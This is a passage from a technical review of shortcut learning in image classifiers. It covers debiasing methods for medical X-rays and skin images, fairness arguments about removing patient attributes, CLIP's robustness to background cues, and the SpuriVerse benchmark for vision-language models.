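where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities at layer i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The student can therefore lower its loss by using the shortcut only if its predictions stay close to those of a teacher that never saw it.

The researchers added three artificial shortcuts to CheXpert X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and to ISIC skin images labelled as malignant or benign. One was faint noise over the whole image, meant to imitate scanner traces. The others were a small square in a fixed place and one in a random place, meant to imitate hospital tags and treatment devices. They trained the teacher model on 20% of the images.

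Sensitivity is the share of positive cases a network detects. The table gives the difference in sensitivity between images that follow the association between the shortcut and the label and images that break it. A difference of 1 means the network detects every positive case in one set and none in the other. In all rows but the first, the shortcut had a 95% association with the label in training. CutMix, a general training technique, replaces part of each image with a piece of another.

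| Method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | X-rays, random square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no planted shortcut | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
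| Teacher and student | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Most methods did much worse on the noise than on the squares. The difference was clearest for CutMix, probably because it can cover a square or move it to another image, whereas every piece of a noisy image contains noise. This difference matters in medicine because scanner traces, like the noise, are often spread over the whole image, as in the NIH X-rays.

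Boland and colleagues also measured how confident ordinary networks were at each layer. Noise made them overconfident from the earliest layers, while squares did so only in later ones. This helps explain why the student needs guidance throughout the network. When the teacher guided only the final output, the difference in sensitivity for X-rays with a fixed square was 0.66, compared with 0.08 when it also guided five intermediate layers. (In that test, the square matched the label in every training image.)

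The size of the advantage over other methods is less certain. Boland and colleagues ran group DRO and JTT with their inventors' recommended settings, without tuning them for these datasets, and group DRO is known to fail without strong regularisation. Noise also damages the image, so the difference on noisy images doesn't reflect shortcut use alone. A network that never trained on noisy images still had a difference of 0.41 on noisy skin images. At a weaker association of 75%, the student's difference on noisy X-rays was 0.36, only slightly below ERM's 0.45.

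#### How clean must the teacher's images be?

A teacher trained on only 56 skin images still reduced the student's bias substantially. A teacher trained on X-rays from another hospital also worked, though it needed more images. But when Boland and colleagues added a fixed square or noise to just 5% of the teacher's positive X-rays, the student lost a noticeable part of the benefit. Squares placed at random did little harm, even at 15%.

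Subtle scanner differences resemble the noise and are the artefacts that a person checking images is most likely to miss. The method works best if the developer can find and exclude the shortcuts that a network learns most easily, which aren't always easy for a person to see.

### Generated X-rays for auditing and retraining

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadCF, an image generator that can redraw a patient's X-ray as if it had been taken from a different view. Patients who can stand usually have their X-rays taken from behind, while those who have to lie down have theirs taken from the front. Severe pleural effusion makes patients less mobile, so a classifier can use the view as a shortcut for detecting it.

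The researchers selected NIH images to make ten training sets that linked effusion increasingly strongly to X-rays taken standing, the opposite of the pattern they expect in practice. In the least skewed set, 17.9% of X-rays taken standing and 9.9% of those taken lying down showed an effusion. In the most skewed set, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%.

In one audit, researchers changed the view in each test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. The share of changed answers rose from 11% for the least skewed training set to 47% for the most skewed. Flips, small shifts and colour changes showed no such pattern, so the rise wasn't due to a general sensitivity to altered images. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, which alone would not have identified the view as the problem. This audit method doesn't require a set of real test images without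 the association.

Xing and colleagues then added images with changed views to the training data. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of enlarging the most skewed training set.

| Images added to the training data | AUC, real images | AUC, view changed | Answers that changed with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% |
| Copies of rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 46.8% |
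| Cropped, rotated or recoloured images | 0.714 | 0.528 | 65.5% |
| Generated images with the other view | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% |

Training on the generated images made the classifier's predictions much more stable when the view changed, but barely changed its AUC on real images. The large improvements were therefore all measured on generated images. To avoid circularity, Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another for the audit, though the two versions may share some flaws.

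Changing an image's view can also change other features. In one test of RadCF, a separate classifier assigned the original effusion status to only 73% of images after the change of view. The classifier's own errors probably explain some of the disagreement, but some of the generated training images may have had the wrong label.

Copying rare images helped less here than rebalancing did in Müller and Berens' X-ray experiment. A likely reason is that the most skewed set had only 31 X-rays of patients lying down with an effusion. Copying gives those X-rays more weight but adds no new examples of the disease.

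### Why the results differ

Two of the X-ray experiments used patient sex as the shortcut but had different results. Rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 in Müller and Berens' experiment, while no method reliably beat ERM in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. One reason is that Müller and Berens used each patient's sex to rebalance the data, while the methods in the other study tried to remove differences between hospitals. Men had higher pneumonia rates than women at both training hospitals, so removing differences between the hospitals need not remove the shortcut. The experiments also differed in the disease, the strength of the association and the test hospital, so the use of sex labels may not explain the whole difference in results.

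Rebalancing worked well even when the shortcut was sex, a natural attribute that leaves real traces in an X-ray, rather than something the researchers had planted. The favourable experiments are artificial mainly because the researchers set the strength of one association and then changed it in the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real spurious correlations are subtler and harder to isolate, and that methods such as IRM may need training data from a wider variety of hospitals than developers usually have.

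Labels also become less useful as the number of shortcuts grows. Bissoto and colleagues' seven artefacts, each present or absent, and two diagnoses form 256 possible groups. Their 2,594 ISIC images average about ten per group, but in practice many groups would be empty, making it impossible to rebalance every combination. Adversarial training can still run, but it was one of the weaker methods on the X-rays with sex as the only shortcut.

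External tests can show whether a debiasing method works in medical imaging only if the shortcut being corrected is a natural one. Boland and colleagues' student network detected pneumothorax on MIMIC X-rays with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the planted shortcut, compared with 0.46 to 0.69 for ERM. But a network trained on X-rays without planted shortcuts scored 0.74, so the student mostly recovered the performance lost to the planted shortcut. The "clean" X-rays used to train the teacher lacked only the planted marks. If they included chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, the teacher could have learned to rely on drains, and the student could have learned this from the teacher.

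A stronger test would correct a natural shortcut at one hospital and measure the effect at others. The 2024 study of demographic shortcuts by Yang, Zhang and colleagues comes closest, and it found that the improvement at the original hospital did not reliably carry over to other hospitals.

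## When is it wrong to remove an attribute?

Müller and Berens could treat patient sex as a shortcut because they had created its association with disease by choosing which X-rays to train on. Other associations are real and will last. For example, Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a classifier that ignores age discards evidence a doctor would use.

### A disease that is more common in older patients

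Suppose a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a certain finding on a scan is three times as likely with the disease as without it. By Bayes' theorem, the finding triples the odds of disease:

- Older patients: 0.3/0.7 × 3 = 1.29, a probability of 56%
- Younger patients: 0.1/0.9 × 3 = 0.33, a probability of 25%

A model that can't use age must give both groups the same answer. If the groups are equally large, the overall prevalence is 20%, so the odds of illness given the finding are 0.2/0.8 × 3 = 0.75, and the model gives everyone with the finding a probability of 43%. If doctors order a biopsy when the probability is above 50%, they will never order one based on this model, even though more than half of the older patients with the finding are ill.

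Age matters this much only because the finding is weak evidence of the disease. If the finding were 1,000 times as likely with the disease as without it, the correct probabilities would be 99.8% and 99.1%, and ignoring age would make almost no difference.

The age-aware model has learned the prevalences at its own hospital, which may differ at other hospitals. The table gives the probabilities for older and younger patients with the finding.

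| Prevalence, older and younger | Correct | Age-aware model | Age-blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10%, as in training | 56% and 25% | 56% and 25% | 43% and 43% |
| 20% and 20% | 43% and 43% | 56% and 25% | 43% and 43% |
| 10% and 30% | 25% and 56% | 56% and 25% | 43% and 43% |

When the association reverses, the age-aware model is wrong by 31 points for both groups. The age-blind model is wrong by at most 18 points in any of these three cases. Ignoring age therefore makes the model less accurate where the association holds, but limits the error where it doesn't.

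A hospital that knows its own prevalences can do better by keeping the age-aware model and rescaling the odds, as long as the disease looks the same there. For older patients with a prevalence of 10% instead of 30%, the odds become 1.29 × (0.111/0.429) = 0.33, which gives the correct probability of 25%.

### Three causes of an association

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, distinguish three reasons why a patient attribute can help to predict a label. (The article appeared in a journal in 2024 as *A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging*.) They divide an image into features caused by the disease, X_Z, and features caused by the attribute, X_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the second kind adds nothing to the first:

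P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Removing an attribute can fail because groups differ in how common a disease is, how it looks in images, or how people label it. Each of these differences can be legitimate or a distortion.

| Difference between groups | Legitimate example | Distortion | Remedy for the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatologists changes how common cancer appears to be in each racial group | Collect more data, rebalance, or remove the attribute |
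| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | One region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | Collect better data |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts labels less accurately from reports in one language | Relabel consistently |

Jones and colleagues recommend ERM for the legitimate differences, and sometimes giving the model the attribute if it can't be inferred from the image. Among the distortions, removing the attribute is a natural remedy only for the one in the first row. If the groups differ in presentation, the same features can carry information about both the attribute and the disease, so a method that removes one may damage the other. If they differ in annotation, some labels are wrong, probably in the test set too, so a test score can't show whether debiasing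 has worked.

Images and labels alone are not enough to tell a legitimate difference from a distortion with the same causal structure. Every debiasing method therefore relies on an assumption about where the association came from, whether or not its developers state it. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would persist in deployment, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept its use.

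Whether to keep an attribute depends on whether its association with the label holds among the patients for whom doctors will use the classifier's answer. Chest drains are associated with pneumothorax at nearly every hospital, but not among untreated patients, so persistence across hospitals is not enough to justify keeping the attribute.

### Does a network use everything it encodes?

Concern about race and sex as shortcuts grew when researchers found that networks recognise them easily. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospital systems outside the training data, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, although radiologists generally consider the task almost impossible. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and using a combination of age,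 sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65.

The networks still recognised race after filtering made the images so unclear that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing race from medical images may be impossible. But the finding doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to other institutions.

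Gichoya and colleagues also suggest that diagnostic models use their ability to recognise race, but their experiments tested only whether models can recognise it. A common way to test whether a model uses race is to take a network trained to detect disease, keep its features fixed, and train a new last layer to predict race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) shows why a positive result is weak evidence that the model uses race. On CheXpert, the AUC for recognising Black patients was 0.78 with features from a disease detector trained on all patients and 0.79 with features from one trained only on White patients. It was also 0.78 with features from an ImageNet network not trained on X-rays, and 0.67 with random, untrained features.

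A new last layer can use information that the original one did not use, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers. So if a simple classifier can recover a patient's sex from a network's features, that is not evidence that the network's diagnosis depends on sex.

Glocker and colleagues also found that, with one decision threshold for everyone, the CheXpert network wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of the Black patients who did have a finding, against a target of 20% for all patients. The difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test set to match the racial groups on age and disease prevalence, but the network remained worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that it used race, and they mention wrong labels as another possible cause.

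Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether classifiers use an attribute. They used six pretrained networks to extract features from MIMIC-CXR X-rays, then subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from the attribute. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings and measured how far its AUC fell.

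| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Mean fall in AUC after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended most on attributes strongly associated with the findings, rather than those the features encoded most strongly. Removing race also left the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups almost unchanged, going from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of that gap may be noise from small groups.

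The test covers only linear use at one hospital. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recognise sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex classifier might still use them. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead measures whether models that encode an attribute more strongly are also less fair.

### Is an invariant model fair?

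Many methods try to make a network's features independent of an attribute. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that independence requires more than ignoring the attribute. In the age example, suppose the finding appears in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their age. Then 32% of older patients and 24% of younger patients have it, because a larger share of older patients are ill. A model that uses only the finding ignores age, but its predictions still correlate with age.

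Invariant features can require the unequal treatment they are meant to prevent. To make its predictions independent of age, the model would have to treat the same finding differently in the two groups, for instance by ignoring a quarter of the findings in older patients.

Requiring a classifier to flag the same share of two groups forces errors when their disease rates differ, even if the disease is unmistakable. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients are ill, and the classifier flags a share q of each group. Its error rate is at least |30% − q| in the older group and |q − 10%| in the younger group, so the two error rates add up to at least 20%. If it flags 20% of each group, for example, it misses at least a third of the older patients who are ill.

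A weaker requirement is that the features have the same distribution in both groups among ill patients, and likewise among healthy patients. This allows prevalence to differ between the groups. The finding in the example already meets this requirement, but a model that uses only the finding gives both groups a probability of 43%, when the correct figures are 56% and 25%. The requirement also causes problems if ill patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, because the network then has to give different cases similar features.

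Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They suggest that encoding demographic information could even help, because a network could learn the relevant physiology on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into racial or gender categories.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove more generally that removing an attribute cannot improve an ideal model's predictions when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. An ideal model uses the attribute only if it adds information about the label, so removing it either changes nothing or loses that information. This helps explain why debiasing did not beat ERM in MEDFAIR's tests on data like the training data.

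The proof doesn't cover distribution shift, so the researchers ran experiments on skin images, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They distorted the training data for one group of patients by dropping images, corrupting images or changing labels, then tested on undistorted data. Across 660 training runs, they compared ERM with two methods that remove the attribute, including LNTL, which Bissoto and colleagues had tried. Removal improved on ERM only when the distortion affected how the images looked and the attribute was easy to recognise. When the attribute was hard to recognise, removal often did substantial harm, perhaps because the same features also carried information about the disease.

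These results are hard to reconcile with *No Fair Lunch*, in which Jones and colleagues consider removal suitable for distortions in prevalence but doubt that it can correct distortions in presentation. The experiments may have made distortions in presentation look easier to correct than they are, since an artificial corruption of one group's images is probably simpler to remove than a real difference in disease stage.

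### Equality by lowering performance

A method can also make groups more equal by serving everyone worse. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of replacing some of a classifier's answers with coin tosses. If the classifier is right for 95% of one group and 85% of another, tossing a coin for half of the patients lowers these figures to 72.5% and 67.5%, which halves the gap but benefits neither group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making groups more equal by making a better-served group worse off. In medicine, this arguably violates the principle of doing no harm.

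*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) compared a range of fairness methods on CelebA, with gender as the attribute. On average over 13 labels, all the existing methods, including oversampling and adversarial training, lowered accuracy even for the gender on which the classifier was already less accurate. This result doesn't contradict the large gains from reweighting on the CelebA hair-colour task, where the groups combine gender with the label and one of them is very rare.

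Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to networks that fit every training image. As with group DRO, this leaves nothing useful to correct during training. The gap between groups appears only on new images, and a method can close it either by improving predictions or by making them random.

Zietlow and colleagues' own method generates extra faces for the group with the lowest accuracy. With 10,000 training images, it slightly raised accuracy for the worse-served gender, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Judging only by that gap would have meant rejecting the more accurate classifier. With 160,000 images and groups defined by both gender and label, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. This is a real trade-off because the worst-off group benefits. They recommend judging methods by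 worst-group accuracy, which can't improve merely because another group does worse.

### When removal is justified

Removing an attribute is easiest to justify when it is an artefact. A ruler or a hospital's marker in an image has no biological connection with the disease, and its association with the label can change whenever staff or equipment change. In the pooled COVID-19 collections, a network that could not tell the two sources apart would have lost no useful diagnostic information.

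Removing a patient attribute can also be reasonable if the training data misrepresent it, or if its association with disease is likely to change and nobody can measure the new prevalences. Petersen and colleagues accept that invariant features can help when a developer has images but no labels from a new hospital. They also see promise in milder penalties that only discourage a network from encoding an attribute more strongly than necessary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models which encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals. This also supports invariance, although it is a correlation.

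Faulty labels are another reason to worry about attributes that a network can recognise. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Where networks could recognise the group only with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Where recognition was easier, the mislabelled group tended to lose more. The explanation follows from writing the prediction as an average over groups:

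p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

If the image x reveals the group a, the network can learn a separate rule for that group, including its labelling errors. Removing the attribute should help, because both groups would then share one rule and the correct labels would outweigh the wrong ones. But in the 660-run comparison, it gave little benefit when the problem was labelling errors.

Testing removal on real distortions is hard because it requires biased training data and unbiased test data. Jones and Glocker's group notes in its 2024 experiments that researchers seldom know all the biases in a dataset, and that a developer who had unbiased data could simply train on that data.

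## Are large pretrained models free of the problem?

A developer who has only biased training data could instead use a large pretrained model, which needs only the class names to classify images without further training. Such models resist some of the shortcuts that ImageNet classifiers learn, but they also learn shortcuts from their own training data.

### How CLIP classifies images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes each image's list more similar to its own caption's list than to the lists for other captions.

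To classify an image x, a developer writes a sentence t_c for each class c, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image:

f(x) = argmax_c sim(φ_I(x), φ_T(t_c))

Here φ_I and φ_T are the image and text networks, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a cow" and 0.24 to "a photo of a camel", the model classifies it as "cow". This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training images for the task.

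Broad data might weaken any one shortcut. The web has pictures of cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons, and the captions often mention the surroundings. How people choose the images may matter too. ImageNet's makers looked at each picture before including it, which favours typical ones. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* argues that choosing images by their captions alone reduces this bias. (LAION is a family of web collections that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP.)

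Some evidence suggests that CLIP avoids ImageNet's shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) tested it on misleading images that included 50 of Neuhaus and colleagues' spurious features, such as the bird feeders. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling these images from real members of the class, though it did worse with ambiguous names ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) and with writing in the picture. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that removing training images that resembled the test images lowered accuracy by at most 11% of its original value, so CLIP's success on unusual images doesn't come mainly from near-copies in its training data.

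CLIP can still be sensitive to backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds pictured on water in the Waterbirds dataset and 70.1% of those pictured on land. CLIP did not learn the task from the skewed Waterbirds training set, so the gap probably comes from its web training data, where waterbirds are also usually on water.

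### CounterAnimal: photographs chosen by CLIP's errors

Most tests of CLIP's robustness use images collected with ImageNet classifiers in mind. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's own weaknesses. They chose many animals and downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. After discarding unclear photographs and labelling the backgrounds by hand, they ran one version of CLIP on the rest and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group.

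The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model used in the selection correctly classified 97.6% of the polar bear photographs with snow and 70.9% of those with grass. Snow also seems to be the more common background in the training data. Wang and colleagues counted 17 usable pictures with snow and one with grass among the top 100 search results for polar bears in a LAION collection.

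Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard photographs, but so did every ImageNet classifier. Accuracy often dropped less for the ImageNet classifiers, and an earlier version of the paper was titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* This comparison is problematic because the photographs were selected using a CLIP model. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The table gives the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points, for both selections.

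| Model | Training data | Photographs chosen with CLIP | Photographs chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the first set) | LAION, 400 million pairs | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50 (chose the second set) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
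| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

In each version, the model used to choose the photographs had the largest drop. With the same ViT-B/32 architecture, OpenAI's CLIP did worse than the ImageNet classifier on the first set and slightly better on the second. CounterAnimal is therefore evidence that the two kinds of model have partly different weaknesses, but it can't show which kind is more robust. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. For the model used to choose the first set, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts instead of using the one from the selection.

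#### Is the background to blame?

The hard photographs may also differ from the easy ones in ways other than the background. For example, a flamingo is probably flying if the background is sky and standing if it is water. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) tested a CLIP model on CounterAnimal with and without the backgrounds. Removing them lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.6% on photographs with common backgrounds and raised it from 68.0% to 68.4% on those with rare ones. The gap shrank by only about two points, from 15.5 to 13.2. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that gaps of more than five points remained after masking the backgrounds.

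Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined individual errors in *Concept Regions Matter*. They hid different regions of each image from CLIP to find which ones had led to its answer, then compared those regions with the outline of the animal. The background was responsible for 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This method could miss cases where the animal supplied most of the evidence but the background changed the answer. Even so, these findings and the masking results together suggest that most of the drop on CounterAnimal has causes other than the background.

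Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editor to put objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Because the originals were not edited, part of the loss may come from the editing itself, as it did with the composites in ImageNet-9.

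### Does scale help?

On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among models trained on the same two billion LAION images, the drop was 24.2 points for ViT-B/32, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Enlarging the training data helped less. Increasing the number of LAION images from 400 million to two billion reduced the drop for ViT-L/14 only from 17.6 to 16.0 points, whereas training it on a billion carefully filtered images from another collection, DataComp, reduced the drop to 9.4.

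*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), a much larger study, came to a different conclusion about size. It tested 194 openly available CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, measuring zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one known shortcut, and UrbanCars, which has two. The first two rows of the table are rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The last two rows come from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size.

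| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons that improved / got worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

Larger models were reliably better on ImageNet, but not on the worst groups. The loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that size does harm, because the comparisons were almost evenly split and the results varied widely. In the SigLIP2 family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as size increased. In a family of LAION models, it went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4%. The 26 comparisons also overlap, since they include every pair of sizes from only 11 families.

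On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the other object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when neither did. One reason size stops helping may be that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed at 0.50 or above for all four combinations of matching and mismatched background and object.

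The two studies probably reached different conclusions about model size because their benchmarks test different things. If most errors on CounterAnimal come from confusing similar animals, a larger model can reduce them just by recognising animals better. On UrbanCars, the surroundings seem to matter more. In the best case, Rubinstein and colleagues reached 100% accuracy there by showing the classifier only the object.

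Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful filtering of the training data with gains of up to 25 points. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. But this gap can't be due to filtering alone, because models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models did do much better, 81.1% to 52.7%.

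Zero-shot scores also depend on prompt wording. With a different set of 80 prompts, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19 instead of 0.05, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

The best models did well on both benchmarks. One SigLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars, without training on either. Its CelebA score is close to the 90.4% that DFR reached in SubpopBench with group labels. But ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which models will do well. That SigLIP model scored 83.1% on ImageNet, while another that scored 83.0% got only 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

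### SpuriVerse: shortcuts in models that answer questions

Chat models that accept images can answer open-ended questions, so their shortcuts go beyond a fixed list of labels. A model might say that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the picture shows sunshine. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, which Yang, Lee and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, collects such cases from real errors:

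1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which of these errors came from a spurious correlation, and picked out 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted error, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
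4. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 types of shortcut. Each has one original image and the ten generated images with the misleading feature, which makes 1,364 questions.

The researchers tested 15 models, the newest of them from about April 2025. The table gives the results for four.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
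|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original images was 35.0%, which is below chance. Low scores are expected, however, because these images include only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o therefore came last of the 15 models on the original images, but it came third on the generated images, which were not individually selected for its errors. Other models also score lower on the original images if they tend to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

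The scores therefore can't show how often models use shortcuts. The 194 errors that reviewers accepted are only 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.3% of all questions. The true share could be higher, since GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed many cases. A fairer way to build a hard test is to use some models to choose it and then measure other models on new images, as Li did with backgrounds. Much of the difficulty in that test was real, since accuracy dropped only slightly less on new photographs than on those used to choose the test.

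#### Can training remove the shortcuts?

Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images of some types of shortcut and tested it on original images of other types, where accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They conclude that the model learned a general skill of looking past the most obvious clue. However, the tempting answer was wrong in every training example, so the model may have learned to distrust tempting answers. That would also explain why its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss, giving 64.8% on the original images and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

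A simple warning also helped, with a smaller drawback. Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two percentage points.

#### Models released in 2026

All of these SpuriVerse scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published scores for models released in 2026. The 2026 models are much more capable overall, so the old scores are probably a poor guide to how they would do. But better general performance doesn't guarantee less reliance on shortcuts. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which changes the context around objects in images, found that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL could be more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT, even when they did better on general benchmarks. The July 2026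 scaling study doesn't show how the 2026 models would do either, because it covers only open models of the CLIP type.

Testing the newest models is also harder because they have no fixed task. Most methods for finding shortcuts look for groups of images on which a classifier does badly, so they need a known set of labels. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models without specifying a classification task.
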